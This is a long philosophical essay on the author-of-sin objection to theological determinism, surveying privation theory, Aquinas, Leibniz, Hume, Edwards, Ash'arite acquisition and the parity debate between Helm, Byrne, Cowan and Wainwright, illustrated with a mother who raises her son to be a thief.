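# The author-of-sin objection and who is responsible when someone else shapes our choices

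## What does it mean to call God the author of sin?

The author-of-sin objection is an argument in the philosophy of religion against theological determinism, the view that God determines every event, including every human choice. Critics argue that if this view is true, God is answerable when people lie, steal and kill, much as someone who plans a crime and gets another person to commit it is answerable for the crime. Religious thinkers have argued over the charge for centuries. An atheist can also ask the underlying question of who deserves blame for bad acts, and praise for good ones, when one agent has formed the dispositions that led another to commit them.

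Theological determinism is stronger than the belief that God governs the world or knows its future. In their edited volume *Theological Determinism*, Peter Furlong and Leigh Vicens describe it loosely as the view that God has decreed the world to be exactly as it is. Derk Pereboom defines it more precisely as the view that God is the sufficient active cause of everything in creation, whether directly or through other causes. Some theologians dislike that wording because it seems to make God just one of the causes in the world. Heath White defines the view without the word "cause", using G to stand for a complete description of what God intends. His two conditions are that G entails every other contingent fact (every fact that could have been otherwise) and that G comes before those facts in the order of explanation. The second condition excludes views on which God's will merely matches what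 people were going to do anyway.

Determinists also differ about how God determines events. Furlong, in *The Challenges of Divine Determinism* (2019), describes two possibilities. In one, God creates the first state of a universe with deterministic laws, and everything else follows from it. In the other, God acts directly in every event, as a novelist writes every line of a novel. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, gave an example that fits either account. A merchant strays from his companions in a wood, stumbles on a den of thieves, and is killed by them. Calvin wrote that God had determined this death as well as foreseen it. He meant to show that events that look accidental are not. But the merchant is murdered, so God must have determined the thieves' choice to kill him as well as his wrong turn.

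Hart (2019), who defends the view in a doctoral thesis, concedes that most philosophers who believe in God now reject it.

### The argument

Stated briefly, the charge runs:

1. God determines every human choice.
2. Some human choices are sins.
3. Whoever determines a sin is its author.
4. So God is the author of sin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) describes a sin as an action or omission that fails to live up to God's will or commands. For a theological determinist, "commands" is the safer word, because on that view God wills everything anyone does.

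Critics add that a perfect being cannot be the author of sin, and conclude that theological determinism is false. Hardly anyone disputes that people sin, so a determinist who wants to keep the first premise has two possible replies. Furlong and Vicens cite a defender of each. White denies that determining a sin makes God its author, since God can determine a sin without causing or intending it. James Anderson accepts that God is the author of sin in a "relatively thin sense" but denies that this detracts from God's goodness. Neither reply is much use without a definition of "author."

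Others give up the first premise and adopt a different account of providence, God's government of the world. Molinists, who follow the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, hold that God knows what every possible person would freely do in any situation. God uses that knowledge to plan the world and choose the situations people face, but leaves the choices to them. Open theists hold that God leaves some choices open and does not know in advance how they will go, so making free creatures was a risk. Neither view frees God from all involvement in wrongdoing, and determinists reply that knowingly allowing a sin is no better than ordaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Christians of every school face a version of the problem, because they believe that God keeps sinners in existence and cooperates in what they do. The problem is hardest for those who think God causes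 every event.

A second old objection is often raised alongside this one. Furlong and Vicens call it the argument from libertarianism: human beings are free, freedom is incompatible with determinism, and so theological determinism is false. It depends on incompatibilism, the view that nobody can be free and morally responsible if something determines every choice. Compatibilists deny this. Libertarians, in this debate, are incompatibilists who think that people have free will. Most theological determinists are compatibilists. They say that a man who can reason normally and steals because he wants to, without anyone forcing him, steals freely even if God determined that he would want to.

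If compatibilism is true, the argument from libertarianism fails, but the author-of-sin argument still stands, since none of its premises mentions freedom. Compatibilism may even strengthen it, because if determined choices can be free, God could have determined everyone to choose well, freely, every time. An incompatibilist can answer that God could not give people freedom without risking sin. The compatibilist has to find some other reason why God would determine the thieves in the wood to act as they did.

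### Four claims in one phrase

The word "author" covers several accusations, and a human example helps to distinguish them. A mother decides that her son will be a thief. She teaches him to admire thieves and despise shopkeepers, praises his first small thefts, and keeps him away from anyone who might teach him otherwise. At twenty-five he robs a shop, gladly and with a clear head. Someone who calls her the author of that robbery could be making any of four claims.

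| The claim about God | The same claim about the mother | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| God causes the sin | She brought the robbery about | Can God cause a sinful act without causing its sinfulness? |
| God is blameworthy for the sin | She did wrong in bringing it about | Is ordaining a wrong worse than knowingly allowing it? Does blame move to the shaper, or do both carry it? |
| The human is excused | Her son does not deserve blame | Is a person to blame for a choice that someone else designed? |
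| God may not blame the human | She is in no position to condemn him | May whoever shaped a choice blame the one who made it? |

Furlong takes these up separately. In his chapter *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection*, he takes the charge to be only that God causes sin, and examines the old reply that evil is just a privation, an absence of good, and so not something God makes. It is not obvious why merely causing sin should be a problem, since people often cause harm without doing wrong. Furlong suggests, in a passage Vicens quotes in a review of the book, that believers ascribe to God a kind of purity as well as innocence, and that causing sin would sully that purity.

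Blameworthiness is a more serious accusation and, as Vicens explains in the same review, is distinct from the problem of evil. The problem of evil usually turns on whether God could have made a better world. The blameworthiness objection would stand even if God could not, because it rests on the principle, which goes back to St Paul, that one must not do evil so that good may come. Most people would say that the mother had no right to make her son a thief, even if she had excellent plans for the stolen money. A determinist can reject the principle, or say that it does not bind God, who has an authority over creatures that no mother has over a son.

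Some determinists themselves defend the claim that the human is excused. Hard theological determinists believe that God determines everything, but they also accept incompatibilism, so they conclude that nobody deserves blame for anything. Pereboom, the best-known of them, argues that if sinners are not blameworthy, then God never causes a blameworthy act, as Vicens explains in *Theological Determinism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, a murder is closer to a wolf killing a deer, a terrible event in a world that God controls, and every theist already has to accept that such events happen. So a critic who insists that the sinner is excused weakens one part of the case against God and is left with the complaint that God causes terrible things.

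A person can lack standing to blame a wrongdoer even when the wrongdoer deserves blame. To have standing is to be in a moral position to blame, and someone who has just lied to gain an advantage is badly placed to condemn another for doing the same. According to Capes, in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, nobody has standing to blame a person she knows to be blameless, so if sinners are excused, God may not blame them. But if God may not blame them, it does not follow that they are excused. Capes argues that a determining God would lack standing even if sinners deserved both blame and punishment. Similarly, the mother's son may be a real criminal whom the shopkeeper may justly denounce, even though his mother lacks the standing to do so.

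### What the churches wrote

Believers themselves took the charge seriously. The *Westminster Confession of Faith*, published in 1647 by an assembly of theologians meeting under the authority of the English Parliament, became a standard statement of Calvinist belief. It declares at the start of its third chapter that God did "freely and unchangeably ordain whatsoever comes to pass". In the same sentence, it denies that this makes God "the author of sin" or does violence to the will of creatures.

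In that sentence the divines affirmed the first premise and denied the conclusion. Since they certainly believed in sin, they had to reject the third premise, though the sentence gives no reason for rejecting it. They also ruled out the Molinist answer in the next article, where they granted that God knows whatever would come to pass under any conditions but denied that he decreed anything because he foresaw it. They still held that God blames sinners, writing later in the chapter that he ordains part of mankind to "dishonor and wrath for their sin". Their position therefore needs an answer to all four claims. It must show that God neither causes sin in any sense that taints him nor bears guilt for it, that the sinner is still guilty, and that God is still entitled to punish.

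A century earlier, the Catholic bishops at the Council of Trent had addressed the same difficulty. Their *Decree Concerning Justification* of January 1547, which the Catholic broadcaster EWTN reproduces in English, ends with a list of condemned opinions. The sixth is that human beings have no power to make their own ways evil, and that God produces evil works just as he produces good ones. On that view, Judas's betrayal of Jesus would be God's own work as much as the calling of St Paul, whom God turned from a persecutor of Christians into an apostle.

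The bishops left room for saying that God permitted Judas's betrayal. They condemned the view that God produces evil works "not permissively only" but properly and of himself, because it gave God the same relation to the betrayal as to the conversion. The Westminster divines put both events under one decree but insisted that God is not the author of the betrayal. Both bodies found it intolerable to call God the author of sin, and each had to explain why its doctrine did not imply that he was.

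### Hume's dilemma

David Hume raised the problem as an objection to his own theory, and he doubted that anyone could solve it. In section 8 of the first *Enquiry* (1748), he defends what philosophers now call compatibilism. He argues that human actions follow from motives and character as regularly as physical effects follow from their causes. Morality depends on this regularity, he says, because we would have no grounds to blame a person for an act that came from nothing lasting in them. He then imagines an opponent who traces every choice back through a chain of causes to the Creator who set the world in motion. The opponent compares the Creator to a man who lights a trail of powder leading to a mine (a buried explosive charge) and is responsible for the damage however long the trail is.

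The opponent therefore concludes that either no human action is wrong, because all of them proceed from so good a cause, or some are wrong and their guilt reaches the Creator. Limited creatures who start a chain of events can plead that they did not know where it would lead or could not help it, but God can plead neither. Jonathan Edwards, the American theologian of the same period, traced events back to God in much the same way and accepted the result. As Furlong quotes him, Edwards took it to prove that God "designedly orders all things", whereas Hume's opponent treats it as an absurdity.

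Hume thought he could answer the first half of the dilemma, on which nothing anyone does is wrong. This goes further than excusing people, since an excused act is still wrong. Hume allows that every ill may serve the good of the whole, as the Stoics taught, but he remarks that saying so to a man in agony with gout will only irritate him. Likewise, a man who has been robbed is no less angry for hearing that the robbery benefits the universe. On Hume's account, blame arises from how characters and actions affect the people around us, and remote speculation does not remove it. The answer works if one accepts his view that the distinction between vice and virtue is founded on such feelings. A reader who thinks wrongness does not depend on feelings will say that Hume has explained why people go on blaming robbers but has not shown that robbers do wrong.

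He offered no answer to the second half. He wrote that defending absolute decrees while freeing God from being the author of sin "has been found hitherto to exceed all the power ...".

Hume has the opponent give two different verdicts. The opponent first says that wrong actions would involve the Creator "in the same guilt", which suggests that God and the sinner share the guilt. A few lines later he concludes that "the Deity, not man, is accountable", which no longer holds the sinner accountable. The chain of causes alone does not decide between these verdicts. The example of the man who fires a mine is a poor guide here because powder, unlike the mother's son, cannot be guilty of anything.

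Hume also stated the rule about chains more broadly than the theological dispute required. It applies to any being, "either finite or infinite", who produces the first link. The numbered argument works just as well with the mother in God's place, provided that she really does determine what her son will choose. She does not fully determine it, because he might make honest friends, lose his nerve or be influenced by a book, and she could neither foresee all of that nor prevent it. To that extent she can still plead ignorance and impotence. But the plea weakens as her foresight and control increase. A mother who could predict the effect of every lesson, and correct her son each time he drifted towards honesty, could no more make that plea than Hume's Creator could.

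## Can God cause a sinful act without causing its sinfulness?

Many believers who think that God causes every event have answered the charge by saying that God causes the sinful act, but something else accounts for what is wrong with it. If they are right, someone can determine a sin without being its author, at least where "author" means "cause". The oldest version of this answer rests on a theory about what evil is.

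### Evil as a lack

According to the privation theory, evil is the absence of a good that ought to be present. Being unable to see is an evil for a goat but not for a rock, because goats are by nature animals that see. Haratine (2023), in *On the Privation Theory of Evil*, makes the same point about human beings, for whom lacking the power of reason is an evil but lacking wings is not. The theory does not imply that evil is unreal or harmless, since an absence such as blindness can still lead a goat to hurt itself.

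Newlands (2014), in *Leibniz on Privations, Limitations, and the Metaphysics of Evil*, explains how the privation theory, which treats evil as a lack, helped medieval philosophers. They held that whatever exists is good to the extent that it exists, and that God is the source of all of it. If evil were a thing in its own right, God would have made it, and it would also have to be good. Most of them also held that God is an immediate cause of every action and does not merely create agents and leave them to act, yet they could not accept that God is a source of sin. The privation theory let them keep both beliefs, because God could cause everything real in a sin without causing the lack that made it sinful.

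### The limp

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave the classic version in question 79 of the First Part of the Second Part of his *Summa Theologiae*, available in English as New Advent's *The external causes of sin*. He argues that every being and every action comes from God, so the act of sin must too. But a sin is an action with a defect, and the defect comes from the created will, which falls away from the order God gave it. He compares sin to a limp, in which the power to walk produces the movement and the crooked leg produces the defect.

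The previous section described a young man whose mother raised him to be a thief. On Aquinas's account, God causes his steps towards the shop, the strength in his arm, and even his choosing, considered as an activity of his mind, but does not cause the choice to fall short of the moral law.

The comparison with a limp works because the power to walk did not bend the leg. Newlands reports that Aquinas and the later Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez traced a sin no further back than the creature's misuse of freedom. In their view, nothing before the choice explains why the person sins rather than not. A theological determinist cannot stop at the creature's misuse of freedom, because if God determines every choice, God also determines when and how far each person's will goes wrong. In the comparison, the power that moves the leg would also have bent it. The comparison is therefore most useful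 to the people who need it least, those who already believe that God leaves the choice open.

Aquinas's position is hard to classify. Vicens, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that he seems to have been a theological determinist at least some of the time. W. Matthews Grant, his main defender in the recent debate, does not call him one.

### Leibniz's two paintings

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked the privation reply as a young man, in a short paper of about 1673 called "The Author of Sin". He called it a "manifest illusion" that describing sin as a lack clears God of blame. He did not object to the description itself, and according to Newlands he accepted that the moral side of sin consists in not conforming to the law.

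An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* quotes his example of a painter who makes two pictures, one a smaller copy of the other. Leibniz argues that it would be absurd to call the painter the author of everything real in both pictures but not of what the smaller one lacks, because the lack follows from what the painter did and needs no author of its own. In another early work, he compared the privation theorists to someone who claims to have caused the number three but not its oddness. The encyclopedia illustrates the traditional reply with a doughnut, where the baker makes the cake and the hole is not a second ingredient. The doughnut supports Leibniz's view at least as well, since a baker who makes a ring also determines that there will be a hole.

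Leibniz argues from the premises that the sinfulness of an act follows from its positive features and that anyone who knowingly brings something about is responsible for what follows from it. God knowingly brings about the positive features, so God is responsible for the sinfulness.

A follower of Aquinas can hardly dismiss the second premise, since Aquinas himself writes in *Summa Theologiae* that whatever causes a positive thing indirectly causes any lack that follows from it. A better reply attacks the first premise. The power that produces a limp would produce an even stride in a sound leg, so the limp does not follow from the power alone. Likewise, the argument goes, what God gives the robber could have gone into an honest act. This reply is fair if God supplies something general that creatures then direct. But on a determinist's account, God also settles that this man will take this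 money from this shopkeeper without his consent. An act with all those features necessarily conflicts with the law against theft.

Leibniz also objected that the privation theory excuses sinners as well as God, because if nobody is the author of a lack, the sinner is not its author either. He mocked the theory's defenders as lawyers for God whose arguments would leave every sinner unpunishable. Newlands thinks that the medieval writers had an answer. In his view, they held that the created will causes sin. They used the privation theory only to show that God *need not* cause sin even though he causes every act, and they relied on other grounds for believing that he does not. Newlands doubts that this would have satisfied Leibniz, who wanted a demonstration of God's innocence.

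### Why charge only the sinner?

The robber's will fails to follow the moral law, and God fails to make it follow. Both are failures to do something, so even as a claim about what is possible, the answer needs a principle that explains why only the robber's failure counts as a cause.

Aquinas also considers whether God causes sin by sometimes withholding help that would prevent it. He points out that we say a pilot wrecked a ship by not steering it only if the pilot was both able and obliged to steer. Grant has turned this into a general test, which Vicens (2012), in *Divine Determinism*, sets out and criticises. Grant starts with an aquarium where fish food is still floating hours after someone dropped it in. We explain this by the fish's failure to eat, not the plants'. Grant proposes that someone causes an effect by not acting only if the missing action would have prevented the effect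 or made it unlikely, and the person had the power to perform it and ought to have done so.

The robber meets all three conditions. He would not have robbed the shop if he had kept the moral rule in view, he could have kept it in view, and he should have. God meets the first two conditions, but Grant says that God does not meet the third, because God is subject to no rule outside himself and has no unfulfilled nature that he must act to complete.

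Vicens replies that someone can cause something by omission without having a duty to act. Requiring such a duty does help explain why we say that houseplants died because their owner did not water them, and not because the neighbours did not. But it makes what God causes depend on what God ought to do, and a critic who believes that God ought not to have determined the robbery will say that the condition is met. The privation theory was supposed to show that God does not cause sin at all, but with this condition added, it shows that only to someone who already agrees that God has done nothing wrong.

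Vicens also doubts that sinfulness is always a lack. Many sins are things people do, such as killing or lying. A defender can say that the killer lacks compassion, but following the philosopher Todd Calder, Vicens points to a torturer who wants others to suffer because their pain gives her pleasure. Without that desire, she would still lack compassion but would be merely callous, so her malice consists in something she has. Grant instead locates the defect in the act's failure to conform to the moral standard, and he defends that view against five objections in *The Privation Account of Moral Evil* (Grant, 2015). Vicens answers that one could just as well describe this failure as the presence of a property, that of violating a rule. And if it is a lack, it is a lack of a moral property, which need not be a lack of *being*. The theory needs a lack of being because it holds that God causes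 everything that has being. This objection is stronger than the torturer example because it applies to every sin, not only to malicious ones.

Peter Furlong, who takes a sympathetic interest in theological determinism, also finds the reply inadequate. In *Is God the Cause of Sin?*, Furlong (2014) tests whether its simple form can reconcile three statements: God's activity guarantees every event in the world, people sin, and God is not the cause of sin. He concludes that its defenders can rebut some criticisms but cannot reconcile the three. Grant (2016) disagreed in *The Privation Solution*. In *Moral Evil, Privation, and God*, Grant (2017) answered two objections close to Leibniz's but conceded that the solution has a limitation.

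In his 2019 chapter *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection*, Furlong considers a version of the privation theory on which the defect in a sin comes from a further privation, and not from God or any human act. He offers three arguments that this is not enough. He then suggests that determinists make the bolder claim that nothing can cause a privation, since a privation has no being. That would clear God at once, but it brings back Leibniz's complaint about unpunishable sinners, because if nothing causes the sinfulness of the robbery, the robber does not cause it either. A determinist could say that the robber is guilty anyway, because the defective act is his. But then what mainly explains why he is guilty and God is not is that the act is his and not God's, and the theory of privation adds very little to that explanation.

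### Leibniz's river

From the mid-1680s Leibniz wrote about privation with much more respect, saying the old reply was more solid than it first seemed. Newlands argues that Leibniz had changed the theory but kept the name. On his later view, evil comes from the limits every creature has simply because it is not God. God finds these limits in his understanding of what each possible creature would be, much as he finds the truths of geometry there, and does not choose them.

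The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* describes Leibniz's illustration. A river carries a heavily loaded barge more slowly than a light one. The current causes the barge's motion, and the load accounts for its slowness. Leibniz holds that God likewise gives creatures all the perfection in their actions, and their own limits account for any perfection the actions lack.

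Aquinas and Suárez would have rejected Leibniz's attempt to explain sin by creatures' limits. A creature is not evil because it lacks God's perfection, just as a man is not evil because he lacks a lion's strength. Limits explain at most how a creature *can* sin. The encyclopedia likewise notes that being limited differs from being malicious, since there might have been limited creatures who never sinned. And although the river in Leibniz's analogy did not load the barge, his God considered every possible creature, knew how each would act, and chose which to create.

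Leibniz therefore also needed to say that God permits sin without willing it. He had defined permission in an early dialogue, the *Philosopher's Confession*. Someone permits an evil if he wills neither the evil nor its absence, but wills something else that he knows the evil will follow from, and believes he has an overriding duty to will that other thing. On this definition, someone can arrange everything that leads to an evil and still count as permitting it.

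### Edwards's sun

Jonathan Edwards accepted that consequence openly. In *Freedom of the Will* (1754), in the section CCEL reproduces as *Concerning that objection against the doctrine which has been maintained*, he asks his opponents what they mean by "the author of sin". He considers it blasphemy to call God that if the phrase means the one who commits the sin. But he agrees that God is the author of sin if it means one who permits the sin and, for wise and holy ends, arranges events so that it will certainly follow. He still dislikes the phrase, because people usually mean something worse by it.

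His opponents were Arminians, Protestants who denied that God determines the will. One of them, the English clergyman Daniel Whitby, had quoted a philosophers' maxim that we must trace a necessary failure to whatever made it necessary. If people cannot avoid sin without God's help, and God withholds that help, then by that maxim God causes the sin.

Edwards answered by comparing God to the sun. The sun's presence warms the air and makes gold and diamonds shine. When the sun sets, darkness and frost follow just as surely, but it does not produce them as it produces light. If it did, we might infer that the sun was dark and its beams "black and frosty". In fact, the cold that follows its departure is evidence of how hot it is. Edwards says sin arises in the same way when God withholds his influence, so it gives us no reason to think there is anything evil in God.

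This is a good argument against inferring an evil nature from an evil result. But it does not clear God of responsibility for the result, because the sun does not choose to set. Aquinas had already noticed this difference. When a house is dark because someone has closed the shutters, he says, the sun is not the cause, since it does not choose to hold back its light. God does choose to withhold grace, so he is a cause of the blindness and hardness of heart that follow. Aquinas softens this by adding that God withholds grace only where he finds an obstacle, as a punishment for earlier sin. That leaves the first sin unexplained, and determinists hold that God also determines who puts up the obstacle.

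Suppose a doctor's drug keeps a patient's violent impulses in check. The doctor wants a rival dead and stops the drug, knowing that the patient will then attack the rival. She did not strike the blow, and the attack does not prove that her drug was poisonous. But nobody would accept as a defence that she only withdrew the drug. Edwards would say that God, unlike the doctor, has holy purposes. Whether purposes can justify ordaining a sin is a separate question, and someone who appeals to them is no longer denying that God ordained it.

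Edwards's examples also include much more than withdrawal. To show that his opponents face the same difficulty, he lists what God had to arrange, or knowingly allow for, before Judas betrayed Jesus. Judas had to be born at a certain time and place, meet Jesus, feel inclined to follow him, stay healthy long enough to reach Jerusalem, and hear the rebuke at Bethany that stirred his resentment. Edwards also cites the Bible's description of King Nebuchadnezzar as God's battle-axe against the nations, which implies that God actively used him. The word "disposer" fits these cases, but the picture of a setting sun doesn't.

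The distinction between committing a sin and arranging for someone else to commit it still holds. Judas, not God, betrayed Jesus. But the distinction does not settle whether the arranger did wrong, as Edwards himself says in *Freedom of the Will*. He writes that if it is wicked to produce wickedness in another, then the producing and the wickedness it produces are two distinct wicked things.

### The novelist and her characters

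Another reply concerns how God causes things rather than what evil is. Theologians who speak of secondary causes hold that created things have real powers of their own and that God, the primary cause, works through them. Fire really heats a pan, for example, while God gives the fire its existence and its power to heat. Each is a complete cause at its own level, so they don't divide the work as two men pushing a cart do. On this view, a robber really does rob a shop, and God does not commit the robbery alongside him.

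This does not show that God bears no responsibility for the robbery. Aquinas suggests a way to separate God from the sin by analogy: if a servant acts against his master's orders, we do not ascribe the act to the master. But suppose the master forbids a theft after secretly arranging things so that the servant is certain to commit it. By stealing, the servant disobeys the order but carries out the master's plan. On the determinist's view, every sinner is in this position, breaking God's commandment while doing what God decreed.

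Hugh McCann, a contemporary philosopher, argued that God's causing is of a different kind. According to Vicens's encyclopedia article, he compared God to a novelist, who "never makes her creatures do something; she only makes them doing it". A human manipulator pushes an existing person, who has his own plans, towards some act, whereas God makes the person and what the person is doing in a single act. On this view God does not act *on* us, and McCann concluded that being determined by God does not threaten our freedom in the way that being determined by earlier events in nature would.

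The comparison does avoid picturing God as an intruder who overrides the will. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* do not think Dostoevsky forced Raskolnikov to kill the pawnbroker. Still, Raskolnikov kills her because Dostoevsky wrote the story that way. Vicens objects that the usual argument against freedom in a deterministic world relies on the fact that the ultimate causes of our acts are outside our control. God's will is also outside our control, whether he overrides our wills or creates us already willing the act.

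Other theologians go further and say that God is not a cause in anything like the way creatures are. Vicens answers with a dilemma about freedom, which applies equally to authorship of sin. If God's determining is nothing like ordinary causing, the analogy between them is empty, as Thomas Tracy has pointed out, and nobody knows what it means to say that God determines our acts. If it is somewhat like ordinary causing, the original questions still apply, and calling them confused does not answer them.

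Comparing God to a novelist has a further weakness as a defence of God. We do not blame a novelist for the murders in her book because nobody really dies, but believers hold that the people God creates are real. If the pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* were real and felt the axe, readers would want to know why the author had written the scene.

### Creating an act and acquiring it

Muslim theologians had argued about a similar division three centuries before Aquinas. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who died around 935, founded the Ash'arite school, which taught that God creates every human act and the human being "acquires" it. Al-Ash'ari contrasted a man who trembles with a man who walks as he pleases. God creates both movements, but in the walking man God also creates an accompanying power, through which the movement becomes his own act. On the usual reading, this power does not cause the movement.

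The Mu'tazilites, the rival school in which al-Ash'ari had trained, held that people produce their own acts, since otherwise God would be unjust to punish them. They argued that whoever makes an injustice is unjust. Al-Ash'ari replied that God creates injustice that belongs to someone else, just as he creates motion in a body without himself moving. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because bringing about a theft, unlike setting a stone in motion, requires an excuse.

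They also asked what acquiring adds. If the man's power helps to bring the act about, God is not its only creator, but if it does not, the man seems to have contributed nothing for which he could deserve punishment. 'Abd al-Jabbar, a leading Mu'tazilite of the next century, concluded that the idea of acquisition was unintelligible. An Ash'arite can still point to the felt difference between trembling and walking. That difference is real, and many compatibilists would agree that it shows some acts are ours in a way that others are not. But it is a difference only between the human movements, since God's part in both is the same.

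### What a created shaper could say

Most of these arguments do not excuse the mother who raised a thief. Aquinas says that a human being causes another's sin by inclining his will to it, which applies directly to her. He exempts God because God turns all things towards himself as their proper end, but she turned her son towards stealing from shops. Grant's exemption does not cover her either, because she has duties to her son and to the shopkeeper.

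The limp analogy does help defend someone who shapes another person's choices by supplying an ability but not the motive. A driving instructor whose former pupil drives a getaway car contributed the driving skill but not the greed. An AI system that had taught someone to write persuasively would be in a similar position if he later committed fraud, provided that it had not also made him dishonest and that nobody had reason to expect the fraud. Having only withdrawn help is sometimes a defence too. A friend who has spent years keeping a gambler out of casinos may move abroad without becoming the author of his next bet, depending on what she owed him and why she left.

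McCann's reply does not apply to any created shaper, because he built it on a contrast between God and such shapers. The mother worked on a boy who already existed, and a machine that altered someone's values would be working on a person who already had some. Al-Ash'ari's formula does not apply either, since neither the mother nor the machine creates another person's act. Only Edwards's distinction applies fully, and it does little to excuse the mother. She did not rob the shop, but she may have done a different wrong by making her son a robber.

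## Is ordaining a wrong worse than knowingly allowing it?

Even if all those defences fail and God does cause sin, in whatever sense of "cause" the critic likes, the critic must still show that God does wrong by causing it. Determinists say that God has a good reason for every sin he ordains. Many add that other believers are badly placed to object, because almost everyone who believes in God thinks that he could have stopped Judas from betraying Jesus and did not. If God was innocent when he let the betrayal happen, they ask, why would he be guilty if he ordained it? Philosophers call this a parity argument because it puts the two views on a par.

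### Helm and Byrne

Paul Helm, a Calvinist philosopher, has used this kind of argument more than once. In *Eternal God* he answered the atheist Antony Flew, who had claimed that a God who determines what people do manipulates them. Helm denies that God manipulates anyone. But as Helm (2009) explains, his argument was only that Flew, as a determinist himself, would have to say that our genes manipulate us too. Philosophers call this an *ad hominem* argument because it starts from what an opponent already believes, and it proves nothing to someone who does not share that belief.

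Peter Byrne attacked Helm's account of providence in *Helm's God and the Authorship of Sin* (2008), a chapter in a volume of essays for Helm. He asks how the account is consistent with St Paul's rule that one must not do evil so that good may come. In traditional moral theology, this rule forbids murder even for the sake of a greater good, yet Helm's God has, in words that Vicens quotes from the chapter, "precisely planned, purposed, and necessitated" murders for that reason. Helm holds that the vision of God after death will make up for even the worst evils. Byrne replies that what God had done to bring this vision about would lessen its value, even for victims who shared in it.

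The rule does not settle the matter by itself, because a determinist can appeal to Edwards's distinction between committing an evil and arranging for it. In human cases, though, that distinction seldom helps the arranger. For example, someone who hires a killer still breaks the rule, even though the killer does the shooting.

In a 2010 reply to Byrne in *Religious Studies*, Helm doubts that there is much of a moral difference between determining an evil and knowingly allowing it. He argues that even if people have the kind of freedom that libertarians believe in, God created Hitler and kept him alive, knowing for certain that Auschwitz would follow and able to stop it at any time. Steven Cowan, another compatibilist, discussed the reply later that year in a post for the Evangelical Philosophical Society, *Compatibilism and Authorship of Sin* (2010). On Cowan's view, God causes someone to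 do an evil act to bring about a greater good, while on the libertarian view God "knowingly intends and permits" someone to do it to bring about the same good. Cowan assumes for the sake of argument that the human being is responsible either way, and he challenges libertarians to name a morally significant difference.

Byrne had already named one difference. On the usual free-will view, he says, God gives people freedom and foresees that they will misuse it, but the harm they do is incidental to God's purposes. Cowan removes this difference before the comparison begins by using the word "intends" in his second statement. He uses it because he thinks that a God who governs the world closely and foresees everything must have planned on the evils he allows. Whether Cowan is right may depend on the evil in question.

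### Three accounts of the betrayal

The parity argument long predates Helm. Edwards used it against the Arminians, and William Wainwright revived it in *Theological Determinism and the Problem of Evil* (2001). Vicens sets out Wainwright's argument in detail, using Judas's betrayal of Jesus as the example. Determinists, Molinists and open theists each give God a different role in that betrayal.

| Account | What God causes | What God intends | What God foresees |
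|---|---|---|---|
| God determines the betrayal | Judas, his situation and his choice | The betrayal, as a step towards a greater good | The betrayal, because he has decided on it |
| God creates the situation knowing Judas would freely betray Jesus (Molinism) | Judas and his situation, but not his choice | Judas's freedom, and perhaps the betrayal too | The betrayal, before he creates anything |
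| God sees the betrayal coming and does not stop it (open theism) | Judas and his situation, but not his choice | Judas's freedom, and preferably his loyalty | Only a risk at creation, but a definite plan by the time Judas has agreed to it |

Wainwright admits that the first two accounts differ. He imagines a machine that flashes red or green at random. A man switches it on after a clairvoyant tells him it will flash green. Green is now certain, but the man has not made the machine flash green, because nothing he did determined the colour. Likewise, the Molinist's God is certain that Judas will betray Jesus when he acts, but does not make Judas do it. Wainwright concludes that only the determining God is the *author* of the betrayal, since an author needs a kind of control that is lost when the chain of causes is broken.

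But he denies that this affects blame. In his view, people are responsible for what they did not bring about if they could have prevented it and knew it would happen unless they stepped in. Vicens gives the example of a man who watches a young child drown in a shallow pool. Few people would think much better of the man because he did not push the child in.

The same principle applies to the open theist's God. When he made the world, he could not be sure that there would be a betrayal. But once Judas had made his bargain with the priests, God knew what Judas meant to do and could have stopped him, for example by sending him a fever. God's ignorance at creation may not do much to excuse him either. Edwin Curley, whom Vicens discusses, argues that it would be reckless to give people freedom without knowing how they would use it.

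The drowning child case shows that someone who stands by needs an excuse, but not that the same excuse would work for everyone who needs one. Suppose the man at the pool was holding up a second child, who would have drowned if he had let go. That would excuse him for not saving the first child, but it would not excuse a man who had pushed the first child under. So even if all three Gods need an excuse, some may have a better one than others.

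### Does intention separate the cases?

Byrne relies on the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. In Aquinas's version, as Wainwright states it, an act with good and bad effects is permissible on four conditions: the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the agent does not use the bad effect to produce the good one, and there is a grave enough reason to allow the bad effect.

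Suppose the mother who raised her son as a thief wanted the stolen money for a children's hospital. Her neighbour takes the only job that will feed her family, though it is in a district where she expects her own son to fall in with thieves. The mother intends her son to steal, while the neighbour only foresees that hers will, so if both sons stay honest, the mother's plan fails and the neighbour's turns out better than she expected.

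A God who determines the betrayal as a step towards something better is like the mother. A determinist might answer that God determines some sins only as side effects, without wanting them for any purpose. But people are excused for side effects because they cannot always get what they want without causing them. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory did not decide how close the houses would stand, whereas a God who determines everything did. If people can be free even when their choices are determined, God could have left out any sin that does nothing for his plan.

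It is harder to say whether the Molinist's God intends sins or only allows them. Christians believe that God saved people through the crucifixion. If God chose this world partly because Judas would hand Jesus over, then he intended the betrayal as a means of saving people, although he did not cause it. A Molinist can reply that the soldiers might have found Jesus some other way, so God used a betrayal he did not need. That reply is reasonable for Judas, but it is less convincing if Molinists have to repeat it for every sin that God turns to good use.

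Writers have often cited two Bible passages as evidence that God and a sinner can intend different things by the same act. In Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him into slavery, and years later in Egypt he saves them and many others from famine. He tells them that they meant harm but God meant it for good. Cowan quotes the verse to show that God's intentions can be good where the human ones are wicked. In Isaiah 10, God calls Assyria the rod of his anger and sends it against his own people. The Assyrian king wants only to destroy nations, with no thought of serving God, and God promises to punish him afterward for his arrogance.

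These passages clear God of malice, but if anything they suggest that he uses evil as a means. Joseph says that God meant "it" for good, and "it" is the sale. Isaiah goes further and compares Assyria to an axe in God's hand. Paul's rule applies to people whose ends are good, so God's good end is no defence. A Molinist can read both the Joseph and Isaiah passages without supposing God determined anyone's choice, since God could have put Joseph in his brothers' way knowing what they would do. But on that reading God still intended the sale, so Cowan is justified in using the word "intends", at least for sins to which the Bible gives a purpose.

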